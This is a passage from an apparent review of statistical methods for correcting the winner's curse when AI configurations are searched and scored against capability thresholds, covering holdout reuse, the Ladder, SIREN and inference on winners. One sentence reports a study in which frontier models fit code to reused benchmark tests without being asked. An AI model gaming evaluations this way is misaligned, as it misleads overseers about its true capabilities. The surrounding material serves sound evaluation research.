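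Real searches combine all three, so the direction of the net bias depends on the details. Shin and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the winner's reported mean to be too high on average. They assign each configuration a value of 1/N if it wins and zero otherwise. The condition holds if improving any one of a configuration's results never lowers its value. They proved that lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best option, satisfies the condition, so the mean it reports for the winner always has a positive bias. They left open whether the same is true of other such algorithms.

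The two biases can occur together, as the running example shows. Suppose all 20 configurations have a true rate of 30%, their errors are independent, and each goes through the ten-task screening. The average recorded score is 25.5%, which is 4.5 points below the true rate, but the best configuration among those that finish all 50 tasks scores about 41.3%, or about 11 points above it.

This search inflates the winner's score by slightly less than the 12.4 points from testing all 20 configurations on 50 tasks each, and it uses about 480 runs instead of 1,000. Spreading 480 runs evenly would test each configuration on 24 tasks and inflate the winner's score by about 17.5 points. Adaptive allocation can therefore reduce the winner's curse for a given number of runs, because it concentrates them on the configurations that might win.

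### How answers leak information about the tasks

These calculations assume that each run provides new evidence. But a search usually reuses the same tasks in every round, and the evaluator learns something about them from each score. If a change to the prompt happens to help on three of the 50 tasks, the evaluator keeps it and builds the next version from it. After many rounds, the configuration may contain many changes that help on these tasks but not on others.

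*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses the scores of earlier submissions to inflate a later one. A contestant who knows nothing about a set of yes-or-no questions submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. The vote is still only 50% accurate on new questions, but its score on the original questions exceeds 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/n), for k submissions and n questions. With 200 submissions and 500 questions, a normal approximation gives the vote a score of about 64%, far more inflated than the 56% or so expected from the best single sheet.

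A language model that leads a search may not need to infer anything from scores, because it can be shown the examples directly. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, the model that rewrote the instruction saw four failed examples from the search set in each round. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studies language models that repeatedly rewrite programs to improve their benchmark scores, and shows that frontier models write code fitted to the reused test settings even when nobody asks them to game the test.

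*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the formal study of this problem. It proved that an evaluator who limits what each answer reveals can safely answer exponentially more questions from one dataset than one who reports plain averages. The reusable holdout and the Ladder are two ways to limit what each answer reveals.

### The reusable holdout

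Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout. The searcher can inspect one set of tasks freely but can reach a second set, the holdout, only through the algorithm. For each configuration, it works as follows:

1. Compute the configuration's score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, report the score from the open set.
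3. Otherwise, report the holdout score with noise added, and deduct one from a budget B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

As long as the configurations are not overfitted, the searcher learns only that the two sets agree. The noise ensures that no single holdout task has much influence on any answer, a property known as differential privacy. With probability at least 1 − β, all of m answers are within τ of the true rates until the budget runs out, provided that the number of holdout tasks is at least on the order of

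(ln(m/β) / τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The required number of tasks therefore depends on the number of questions mainly through its logarithm. It grows faster with the number of cases of overfitting, B, either as B or roughly as its square root.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data where no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 records, and each record had 10,000 attributes unrelated to the labels. Without Thresholdout, an analyst used the holdout to help select 500 attributes, then scored the resulting classifier on the same holdout and got over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so it shows that Thresholdout can work in practice but not that the guarantee applies.

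Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that answering each question from a small random subsample of the tasks can also limit leakage, without added noise, if the answer can take only a few values. The number of tasks needed then grows with the square root of the number of questions, whereas it grows in direct proportion if each question uses fresh tasks.

### The Ladder

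Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning competitions, where contestants see a public score after each submission. The organizer sets a step size η and keeps track of the best published score. If a new submission beats that score by more than η, the organizer publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, the contestant sees the previous best score again and learns only that the new submission was not clearly better.

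The guarantee concerns the gap between the published record and the true score of the best submission so far. After k submissions on n tasks, the probability that this gap exceeds ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) · ln(4k/η) + 1)

With a well-chosen step, the error grows no faster than (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for plain scores under the majority-vote attack. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(ln(k)/n), even if all submissions are fixed in advance. The guarantee weakens if a contestant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of tasks sufficient for a given error grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams that search separately on one task set and pool what they learn would pose the same problem.

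A practical version of the Ladder sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. It withstood the majority-vote attack in a simulation with 4,000 labels. It also produced almost the same top ten as the ordinary leaderboard on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on the competition site Kaggle. That contest had seen little overfitting, so it mainly tested whether the Ladder does harm, rather than whether it helps.

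The Ladder limits the information available to later submissions, but much of the ordinary winner's curse remains. Apart from rounding, the published record is never more than one step below the highest score observed. In the running example, where the top score averages 42.4%, the published record would still average at least about 36% with a step of 6.5 points, while the true rate is 30%.

### What the bounds give for 50 to 500 tasks

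AI evaluators often have far fewer tasks than these theorems were designed for. A simple counting argument, which Dwork and colleagues also use, provides a standard of comparison. Suppose H is the number of different configurations that the search could ever have scored, counting every possible sequence of answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, all their scores are within

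√(ln(2H/0.05) / (2n))

of their true rates with 95% probability. If the evaluator fixes 20 configurations in advance, H is 20. If the search gets only a yes or no after each configuration, there are 2 possible second configurations, 4 possible third ones, and so on, so H is about a million after 20 rounds. If it sees exact scores on 500 tasks, each answer has 501 possible values, and H is about 501 to the power of 19.

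Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that the worst-case bounds in this field are often no better than those from simply giving each configuration its own fresh tasks. They tightened the bound for a method that adds normally distributed noise to every score. They also proposed Guess and Check, in which the evaluator guesses a score and a margin of error from one part of the data and uses a holdout only to check the guess. Each failed check makes later margins of error wider.

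The table gives the resulting margins of error, in percentage points, for a search over 20 configurations at 95% confidence.

| Method | 50 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 configurations fixed in advance | ±26 | ±8 |
| Search on half the tasks, test only the winner on the rest | ±27 | ±9 |
| Search sees only yes or no after each configuration | ±42 | ±13 |
| Guess and Check, half the tasks held out, all checks passed | ±46 | ±15 |
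| Search sees exact scores | ±89 | ±35 |
| Fresh tasks for each configuration | over ±100 | ±37 |
| Ladder, with the best step size | ±87 | ±39 |
| Normal noise added to every score | over ±100 | ±56 |
| Thresholdout, with a budget of one | over ±100 | over ±100 |

With 50 tasks, none of the guarantees is useful. With 500, the Ladder guarantees a margin of ±39 points, which is worse than the ±35 obtained by letting the search see every exact score and counting the possibilities. Thresholdout would need about 1.1 million holdout tasks to guarantee ±10 points, although Dwork and colleagues say that the constants in their proof are not meant for direct use. Both algorithms help when the number of queries is very large, and a search over 20 configurations makes too few to benefit.

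Restricting the feedback to yes or no does help at this scale. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) builds on this idea for agents that repeatedly modify themselves and reuse one benchmark. Its method, REUSE, reveals only whether each change was accepted and divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of decisions. This gives a valid test for each accepted change.

Worst-case margins must hold even against someone who is trying to overfit, so they are much wider than the errors expected from an ordinary search. Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason reuse often does less harm is that an analyst who uses the test set only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one is, in effect, already following the Ladder.

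The bounds can also be too optimistic, because most of them assume that the search sees only the released answers. A language model that reads the failed tasks can write hints for them directly, so the number of released scores no longer limits what it learns. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tests a way around this. One agent searches freely with a validation set, then passes a short prompt to a second agent, which must reproduce the result using only that prompt and the training data. A short prompt has little room for details of particular validation items. On classification tasks, the study also used the Ladder to obtain valid margins narrow enough to confirm real progress.

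A short prompt alone would not guarantee an accurate score on a small suite. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible 20-token prompts, and treating them all as equally likely outcomes gives a margin of ±48 points on 500 tasks. Reaching ±10 points would take about 11,700 tasks.

Splitting the tasks works better on small suites. If the evaluator searches on 250 of the 500 tasks and tests only the winner on the other 250, the margin is ±9 points, however much the search adapted to the first half. The usual normal approximation gives about ±6 points for a success rate of 30%.

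## Studies of held-out re-evaluation

The most direct remedy for the winner's curse is to retest the winning configuration on tasks that weren't used in the search. The new score is an unbiased estimate of the winner's success rate, no matter how the search found it. This requires keeping some tasks out of the search, and specialist suites often have few to spare.

### The procedure

Before the search begins, the evaluator sets aside a random part of the tasks as a held-out set. Neither the people nor the models that write new configurations see these tasks or any scores on them. When the search ends, the evaluator does three things:

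1. Freeze the winner, including its prompt, tools, scaffold, sampling settings and token budget.
2. Write down the analysis plan: the number of runs per task, how to count crashed runs, how to calculate the interval, and how to compare the score with the threshold.
3. Run the winner on the held-out set once, and report that score with its interval.

The plan has to come before the results because choices made afterwards can reintroduce selection. In Starace's study of scaffolds, for example, the treatment of runs hit by a software defect changed one gap from 28 points to 14. The third step is just as easy to undermine, because testing several candidates until one passes turns the held-out set into a second search set. Suppose an evaluator has five candidates, each with a true rate of 30%, and tests them in turn on 50 held-out tasks until one scores at least 40%. If the scores are independent,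 the chance that one of them does is about 36%.

In *MLExpert* (2026), a search model optimized a scaffold for a small solver model, GPT-4.1 nano, on problems from AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition. After the search, the researchers froze the chosen scaffold and tested it on three other years of the competition, with 30 problems a year and three runs of each. With a further stage of training, the search model produced a scaffold that scored 43.7% on these problems, up from 38.1%. Problems from two of the three years were public before the solver's release in April 2025, so the solver may have seen them in training, which holding them out of the search does not prevent.

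### Why the held-out score is unbiased

The winning configuration is frozen before the held-out test, and the held-out tasks had no influence on which one won. The winner solves each fresh task with a probability equal to its true success rate, so its expected held-out score is that rate. This is true whichever configuration wins, regardless of how many competed, how the search allocated its runs, or whether the winner is overfitted to the search tasks. The held-out tasks only need to be a random sample of the tasks the evaluator cares about.

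In the running example, the best of 20 configurations averages about 42% on the 50 search tasks and 30% on 50 fresh ones. Reporting the score from the fresh tasks lowers the chance of reaching the 40% danger threshold from 83% to 8.5%.

Confidence intervals improve as well. In this example, the usual 95% interval around the winner's search score would miss the true rate about 40% of the time, almost always by lying too high. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) compare two coverage guarantees in *Inference conditional on selection*. Unconditional coverage means that the interval contains the winner's true value at least as often as its stated rate, on average over all searches. Conditional coverage means that it does so for each possible winner.

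In one simulation, one candidate was truly better than the rest by four standard errors. The Bonferroni correction, which widens each 90% interval to allow for the number of candidates, produced intervals that contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won. Uncorrected intervals never contained it in those cases. An evaluator who relies on such intervals is most overconfident after picking a poor configuration. Intervals from held-out tasks remain valid even then, because they have conditional coverage, meaning that their coverage holds whichever candidate wins.

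Held-out re-evaluation helps little when scores are precise. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) studied automated searches over machine-learning models on 58 classification datasets. It compared the best test score among the candidates with the test score of the candidate that a separate validation set would have picked. The gap was 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 with 80. A bound based on the √(2 ln K) shortcut was larger, at 1.30 points, partly because it measures the excess over an average candidate rather than a well-chosen one. That bound corresponds to noise of only about 0.4 points per score, compared with 6.5 points in the running example.

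### Running the same tasks again

An evaluator without fresh tasks might rerun the winner on the 50 search tasks. The new runs are independent of the old ones, so this removes the winner's luck from run noise but not from task noise. Of the 12.1 points of inflation that the normal formula gives for independent errors, the amount that survives depends on the tasks:

- If each configuration always solves certain tasks and never solves the others, and these tasks differ between configurations, all 12.1 points survive.
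- If each configuration has a 50% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, and the easier half differs between configurations, task noise makes up 19% of the variance and about 2.3 points survive.
- If all configurations find the same tasks easy, a rerun removes all the inflation, but it cannot reveal whether the 50 tasks are easier or harder than usual.

Rerunning the same tasks can also make a result look more precise than it is. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) ran each scaffold three times on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, giving 90 results from 30 tasks. For a success rate of 30%, 90 independent tasks would give a 95% interval of about ±9 points. If a scaffold gets the same result on a given problem in every run, the interval is about ±16 points. By the same reasoning, the interval for *MLExpert*'s 43.7%, from 90 problems with three runs each,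 is somewhere between ±6 and ±10 points.

Wang notes, however, that repeat runs are enough if only these particular tasks matter, as with a driving test whose questions are published or a specific open problem in mathematics.

### How many fresh tasks are needed

If the true rate is 30%, a held-out test has a 95% interval of about ±13 percentage points with 50 tasks and about ±6 with 200.

To show that a system is below a threshold, the evaluator needs enough tasks for a statistical test to succeed reliably. Suppose the test may wrongly clear a system that is exactly at the 40% threshold 5% of the time, and should clear a 30% system 80% of the time. This second figure is the test's power. The required number of tasks is

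n = [(1.645 · √(0.4 · 0.6) + 0.84 · √(0.3 · 0.7)) / 0.1]²

or about 140. If the true rate is 25%, about 60 tasks are enough, but if it is 35%, the test needs about 580. Showing that a 50% system is above the threshold takes about 150. With only 50 tasks, a system would have to solve 13 or fewer to be cleared, and a 30% system does so just a third of the time.

Detecting a difference between the winner and the default configuration can take fewer tasks than testing the winner against a fixed threshold, because the evaluator can run both configurations on the same tasks. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The difference between their scores must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the evaluator treats the scores as separate samples, but about 8 if the evaluator compares them problem by problem. If the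 evaluator also averages several runs of each problem, a difference of between 2 and 4 points is enough.

These calculations use a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for fewer than a few hundred tasks. If a configuration solves none of 50 tasks, for example, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, which in a test of dangerous capabilities would seem to prove that the ability is absent. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, runs from 0% to about 7%, so the result shows only that the ability is uncommon.

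Tasks from the same source also tend to succeed or fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors that allow for this clustering can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones, and recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. Suppose 50 tasks come from ten sources, five from each, and results within a source have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, so the 50 tasks give as much information as about 23 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±13 to ±19 points. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual clustered standard errors are still too small when a benchmark draws on only two to ten sources.

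### Dividing a budget between search and re-test

Runs used for the re-test can't be used for the search, and a search with fewer runs tends to return a worse winner. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) describes the same trade-off in regression, where using more data to select a model improves the choice but leaves less power to test it. The table shows the trade-off for 1,000 runs and 20 configurations whose true rates average 30% with a spread of 5 points. It assumes independent errors in the search and a new task for each re-test run.

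| Search runs per configuration | Runs left for the re-test | Winner's average true rate | 95% interval of the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 35.7% | none |
| 45 | 100 | 35.5% | ±9 points |
| 40 | 200 | 35.3% | ±7 points |
| 25 | 500 | 34.5% | ±4 points |
| 10 | 800 | 33.0% | ±3 points |

Moving a fifth of the runs to the re-test lowers the winner's true rate by only 0.4 points and provides a usable interval. The re-test needs few runs because it covers one configuration instead of 20.

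Deciding how to split tasks between search and re-evaluation is harder when tasks are scarcer than runs. With 200 tasks in total, searching on 150 gives a winner whose true rate averages about 37.5%, with an interval of ±13 points. Searching on 100 gives 36.9% and ±9 points, and searching on 50 gives 35.7% and ±8. Anything near an even split is reasonable. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) found a similarly flat optimum in the related problem of dividing samples between training a model and correcting its predictions. The share chosen for training varied from 10% to 28%, yet the predicted interval was never more than about 10% wider than the best possible.

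*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how to allocate evaluations within a search. In each search, a language model proposed 80 scaffolds. The researchers divided each of four benchmarks into 300 search tasks, 150 tasks for side checks and about 300 for the final test. Their method, EvalAlloc, runs the first ten scaffolds on all 300 search tasks and each later scaffold on 60 of them, using mostly the same tasks each time. It then repeatedly drops the weaker scaffolds and tests the rest on more tasks, until the last eight have results on all 300.

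With one of the two search programs, the scaffolds that EvalAlloc chose averaged 70.8% on the test tasks, compared with 69.7% when every scaffold ran on all 300 search tasks. EvalAlloc used about half as many evaluations. Leaving out its final round of comparisons lowered the average to 69.1%. These differences are small, given that each setting had three searches and the standard deviation between searches was more than 8 points on one benchmark.

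The final round improves the choice of winner, but it reuses the search tasks, so the winning score from it is still inflated.

### Suites with a few dozen tasks

Specialist suites, such as tests of a particular biological or hacking skill, may have only 40 tasks. An even split leaves 20 for the re-test, which gives an interval of about ±20 points. The result also depends on how the tasks happen to be split. *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference* (2021) notes the common criticism that two people who split the same data differently can select different models and so answer different questions.

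Cross-fitting uses every task for both searching and testing. The evaluator divides the 40 tasks into five groups of eight, searches on four groups, tests the winner on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been used for testing. The average covers all 40 tasks, and its interval would be about ±14 points if the five results were independent. If the evaluator wrote all the configurations in advance, one table of results is enough. An adaptive search has to start over for each group, because otherwise some configurations would be tested on tasks that had shaped them. Repeating the search takes about four times as much computation, and a human who remembers the tasks cannot start over.

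The five searches may also select five different configurations. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other datasets of the same kind, not the error of the model at hand. In an AI evaluation, cross-fitting likewise estimates procedure performance for a search with 32 tasks, rather than the success rate of the configuration the evaluator keeps. Bates and colleagues also showed that the standard intervals can be much too narrow, because each task is used both to choose and to test, which makes the groups' results correlated. They proposed nested cross-validation, which estimates the variance better. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (2026) covers choices that remain unstable from group to group however large the sample. It estimates the correlation between groups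 by resampling, which gives valid intervals in large samples, but 40 tasks is a small sample for either method.

An evaluator can instead split the tasks at random many times and average the held-out scores. This removes most of the chance variation from how the tasks are divided, but none from which tasks were chosen for the benchmark. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with 64 programming tasks, the score from a single split differed from a common reference value by an average of 4.3 points, while the average over repeated splits differed by 1.9 points.

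Only new tasks can reduce the task noise itself, and they reduce it more if they come from new sources. In the example with ten sources, adding 50 tasks from the same sources raises the number of effectively independent tasks from 23 to 27, while adding 50 from ten new sources raises it to 45. New tasks may also be harder or easier than the old ones. Running the default configuration on both sets would show this, because nobody selected the default for its score. When new tasks are too expensive, the remaining option is to correct the original score statistically.

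### How SIREN works

Zhang and colleagues built repeated splits into a complete method called SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split Evaluation). It starts when the search is over:

1. Freeze a shortlist of K configurations found by the search.
2. Take a separate pool of tasks that the search never used, and run every shortlisted configuration on it.
3. Randomly divide the pool into a scoring part and a held-out part. Do this R times.
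4. In each division, turn the scores on the scoring part into weights that add up to one, with better configurations receiving more weight.
5. Take the weighted average of the held-out scores, then average the results over all R divisions.

The weights come from the softmax function. If S_k is configuration k's score on the scoring part, its weight is

w_k = exp(S_k / τ) / [exp(S_1 / τ) + … + exp(S_K / τ)]

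The constant τ, or temperature, controls how strongly the weights favour the best scores. The result is the expected score of a configuration drawn at random from the shortlist, with these weights as probabilities.

SIREN calculates its interval with a multiplier bootstrap. Each task affects the estimate directly, through the held-out scores, and indirectly, by changing the weights when it is in the scoring part. SIREN adds the two effects for each task, subtracts the average total, multiplies the result by a random number from a standard normal distribution, and sums the products over all tasks. It repeats this 2,000 times without new model runs, and the spread of the sums shows how much the estimate would vary with a different pool of tasks. In each repetition, a task keeps the same random number across all models and search budgets, so comparisons between them remain valid.

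Zhang and colleagues proved that the intervals are accurate for large pools if the shortlist is fixed and the weights change smoothly with the scores. Picking only the top scorer does not meet the smoothness condition, because a tiny change in scores can switch the winner. In simulations with 500 tasks and two configurations of similar quality, 95% intervals for the top scorer contained their target as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for softmax weights. In another simulation, with 50 equally good configurations, the highest score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its usual interval contained the true rate only 49% of the time. SIREN's intervals contained it about 94% of the time. These simulations used a temperature of 0.1, while the experiments on real models used 1.

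### The MMLU-Pro study

The main experiment used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. In each subject, Zhang and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models with two prompt-search methods, random search and the prompt optimizer DSPy, at four budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. Each search used 100 questions and produced a shortlist of ten configurations, or six with DSPy. The separate pool had 1,251 questions for mathematics and 1,101 for law.

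They compared four ways of reporting the result with a common reference. The table gives the average difference from that reference in percentage points.

| Subject and search method | Highest score on the whole pool | Winner on one half, tested on the other | The same, averaged over ten splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
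| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The highest score, or naive maximum, was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference. In 109 of the 176 combinations, it led to the same conclusion as the reference about whether the search had improved on the default prompt. SIREN did so in 167.

SIREN's agreement with the reference is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because both apply the same softmax rule to random splits of the same table of scores. The reference is the average over 100,000 splits and SIREN uses ten, so the two could hardly differ by much. Tests on separate questions are more informative, but Zhang and colleagues ran them only for Qwen3-8B on law questions. SIREN's estimate was 0.7 points above the result on fresh questions in one such test and 0.2 points above in another.

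### What SIREN estimates

At a temperature of 1, with scores between 0 and 1, the softmax weights barely distinguish good configurations from bad ones. A configuration that scores 10 percentage points higher than another gets exp(0.1), or about 1.105, times the weight. If nine configurations have a success rate of 30% and one has 40%, the best one gets 10.9% of the weight instead of 10%. SIREN's target is then 31.1%, almost the same as the plain average of 31.0%.

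The common reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and a winner should exceed it even without luck. The table supports this, since most entries are well above zero in the two middle columns, where each winner is scored on questions that were not used to select it. Averaged over all 176 combinations, the naive maximum was 1.85 points above the reference and the ten-split held-out score was 1.04 points above. This suggests that more than half of the 1.85-point gap is a real advantage of the winners over the average configuration. The remaining 0.8 points include luck and the loss from choosing a winner on only half the questions.

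Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with its own target, based on 10,000 redraws of the questions. For the naive maximum, the target is the average quality of the configurations that win when the questions are redrawn. The naive maximum and SIREN perform almost equally well against their targets, with mean absolute errors of 0.22 and 0.24 points. In 165 of 176 cases, each correctly indicates whether the search beat the default. The mean absolute error is 0.56 points for the ten-split held-out score and 1.28 points for the single split.

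The 0.22 points probably understates the inflation of the naive maximum. The redraws treat each configuration's score on the full pool as its true rate, so the naive maximum is correct by definition whenever the same configuration wins again. The measured error therefore includes only the cases in which a worse configuration wins, and leaves out any luck already in the full-pool scores. The true inflation in this study is probably between 0.2 and 0.8 points on average. It is small because the pools had more than 1,000 questions, and would be much larger with 50.

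The choice of target can reverse a conclusion. The model Phi-3.5 scored 19.2% on mathematics with its default prompt. After random search at the smallest budget, SIREN gave the tuned system 17.4%, which implies that the search had made it worse. But the winning configuration scored 23.4% on the full pool, and the two held-out methods gave 23.3% and 23.5%. Both results are correct, because SIREN's figure is for a configuration picked almost at random from the shortlist and the held-out figures are for the winner.

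For a capability threshold, the best configuration usually matters more than the average one. If nine shortlisted configurations have a success rate of 30% and one has 60%, SIREN's target at a temperature of 1 is about 34%. That is below a 40% threshold, even though the best configuration exceeds it. At a temperature of 0.1, the target is about 51%. Lowering the temperature further brings the target closer to 60%, but the weights then come closer to selecting a single configuration, which makes the intervals less reliable near ties. An evaluator who wants the winner's success rate can more simply freeze that configuration and test it on the whole separate pool.

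## Studies of statistical corrections to the winning score

An evaluator who has no fresh tasks for a re-test can still correct the winning score, which leaves every task available for the search. In simulations of choosing among 13 job-training sites, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) found in *Inference on Winners* that choosing with only half of the data lowered the average benefit at the chosen site by about a quarter. But a correction requires assumptions that a held-out test does not, for example about how many configurations were compared or how their errors are related.

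### Bounds that hold for every configuration

Suppose the evaluator wants to show that a success rate exceeds the 40% danger threshold, with at most a 5% chance of a false claim. On 50 tasks, the standard error at 40% is 6.9 percentage points. A single configuration chosen in advance must score 1.645 standard errors above the threshold, or 51.4%. With 20 configurations, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally, allowing 0.25% for each. The winner must score 2.81 standard errors above the threshold, or 59.4%.

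In whole tasks, these bars are 26 and 30 out of 50. A configuration with a true rate of 55% clears the first 72% of the time and the second only 29%. An exact binomial test raises the bars to 27 and 31 tasks, which lowers the chances to 61% and 20%.

The higher bar prevents many false claims. If all 20 configurations have a true rate of 40% and independent errors, at least one solves 26 or more tasks 69% of the time, but at least one solves 30 or more only 6.5% of the time, or 2.7% for the exact bar of 31. The loss of power is also smaller when the search finds several good configurations. If five of the 20 have a true rate of 55%, at least one of those five solves 30 or more tasks 81% of the time.

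Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, explain why such bounds are valid for a winner. If all 20 intervals contain their true rates with 95% probability, then the winner's interval contains its true rate with at least that probability, whichever configuration wins. A Bonferroni correction ensures this 95% probability however the results are correlated. But correcting for 20 configurations is right only if the evaluator fixed them in advance, because an adaptive search could have produced many others.

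Holm's method improves on Bonferroni when the evaluator wants to know which configurations exceed the threshold. It tests the best result at 5%/20, the next at 5%/19, and so on, and stops at the first result that fails. The winner is tested at the same level as under Bonferroni, so Holm's method does not make it easier to show that the winner exceeds the threshold. In the exact test, the required score falls from 31 tasks to 30 only for the seventh-best configuration, after six others have passed.

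Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the errors are correlated. The evaluator can measure the effect of correlation by resampling the maximum:

1. Draw 50 tasks at random, with replacement, from the original 50. Keep all 20 configurations' results on each task together.
2. For each configuration, subtract its original score from its score on the redrawn tasks, and divide by its standard error.
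3. Record the largest of the 20 values.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values in place of 2.81.

Zhang and colleagues use the same principle in SIREN when they need intervals that hold for all models and search budgets at once. The method assumes nothing about the sign of the correlations, which is useful because Viakhirev and colleagues found that one of their nine sets of candidates violated the assumption of no negative correlation.

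The table shows how much the evaluator gains if every pair of configurations has the same correlation. It uses normal critical values and exact binomial probabilities.

| Rule | Score needed | Tasks needed out of 50 | Chance of detecting a true 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration chosen in advance | 51.4% | 26 | 72% |
| Maximum of 20, correlation 0.9 | 55.1% | 28 | 50% |
| Maximum of 20, correlation 0.5 | 58.3% | 30 | 29% |
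| Bonferroni for 20 | 59.4% | 30 | 29% |

At a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for different configurations, the gain is too small to change the number of tasks. The gain becomes valuable for pools of near-identical prompts.

Zrnic and Fithian's own method, the zoom correction, also saves power, but by allocating little of the 5% error allowance to configurations too far behind to win. Its interval approaches an ordinary one when the winner is far ahead of the rest. A configuration drops out of the correction when its true success rate is more than two margins of error below the best. With 50 tasks and success rates near 30%, that gap is 25 to 39 points, so the correction would seldom help on a suite this small.

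### The false discovery rate

The false discovery rate is the expected share of wrong claims among all the claims an evaluator makes. Suppose an evaluator tests a model in 20 hazard domains, such as different kinds of cyberattack, and the model truly exceeds the threshold in 19. Claiming that it exceeds the threshold in all 20 keeps the share of wrong claims at 5%, but the claim about the remaining domain is always wrong. Methods that limit this rate suit a first screening to decide where to test more closely, but they do not limit the chance that a particular claim is wrong.

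A score can also pass a multiple hypothesis test and still be inaccurate. Dzemski, Okui and Wang (2025), in *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing*, point out that estimates can be biased when researchers single out the significant ones. Suppose a configuration with a true rate of 45% must solve at least 27 of 50 tasks for the test to conclude that its rate exceeds 40%. If it passes, that conclusion is correct, but its score is at least 54%, which is at least 9 points too high.

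### Inference on winners

Andrews and colleagues correct the score by asking how a winner's score behaves, given that it won. Suppose the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation e, and the runner-up scored L. The winner must have scored more than L, so its score follows a normal distribution with everything below L cut off. If its true rate is μ, the probability that it scores x or more is

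[1 − Φ((x − μ)/e)] / [1 − Φ((L − μ)/e)]

The value of μ that makes this 50% is a median-unbiased estimate, which is too high as often as it is too low. The value that makes it 5% is a 95% lower bound. The bound has conditional coverage, so it is equally reliable whether a good or a poor configuration wins.

The table applies the formula to a winner that scored 42%, with errors of 6.5 points. Without any correction, the lower bound would be 31%.

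| Runner-up's score | Median-unbiased estimate | Conditional lower bound | Hybrid lower bound | Bonferroni lower bound for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 29% | below 0% | 20% | 24% |
| 36% | 40% | 20% | 22% | 24% |
| 30% | 42% | 29% | 28% | 24% |

When the winner barely beats the runner-up, the conditional bound is too loose to be useful. If the winner's true rate were 10%, it would almost never beat a runner-up that scored 40%, but when it did, it would finish within 2 points of the runner-up 78% of the time. Given the win, a score of 42% is therefore quite compatible with a true rate of 10%. Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof that conditional intervals have infinite expected length.

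The hybrid method limits this problem. It allocates a small part of the permitted error, usually 0.5 of the 5 percentage points, to bounds that hold for all configurations at once, then applies the conditional calculation assuming those bounds are correct. Andrews and colleagues use two-sided intervals. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) derives the one-sided version in the table, which is the form needed for a claim about a threshold. Near a tie, the hybrid method is still worse than Bonferroni because its fallback is a bound at the stricter 0.5% level. It also has only unconditional coverage.

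Andrews and colleagues applied the methods to US neighbourhoods selected for the adult incomes of children who grew up there. Ordinary intervals averaged 1.1 percentile points wide, hybrid intervals 3.6 and conditional intervals 21.5. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid method unless conditional coverage is specifically needed.

Their job-training example shows that a correction can also rule out the winner's curse as an explanation. The San Jose site, one of 13, raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the US government tried to copy its programme at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was −$1,135. The San Jose site was so far ahead of the others that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by $3 at most. Luck in picking the best site could not explain the failure, so the programme probably worked differently elsewhere. Similarly,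 if a scaffold wins clearly but does worse than expected on new tasks, the evaluator should look for differences between the tasks.

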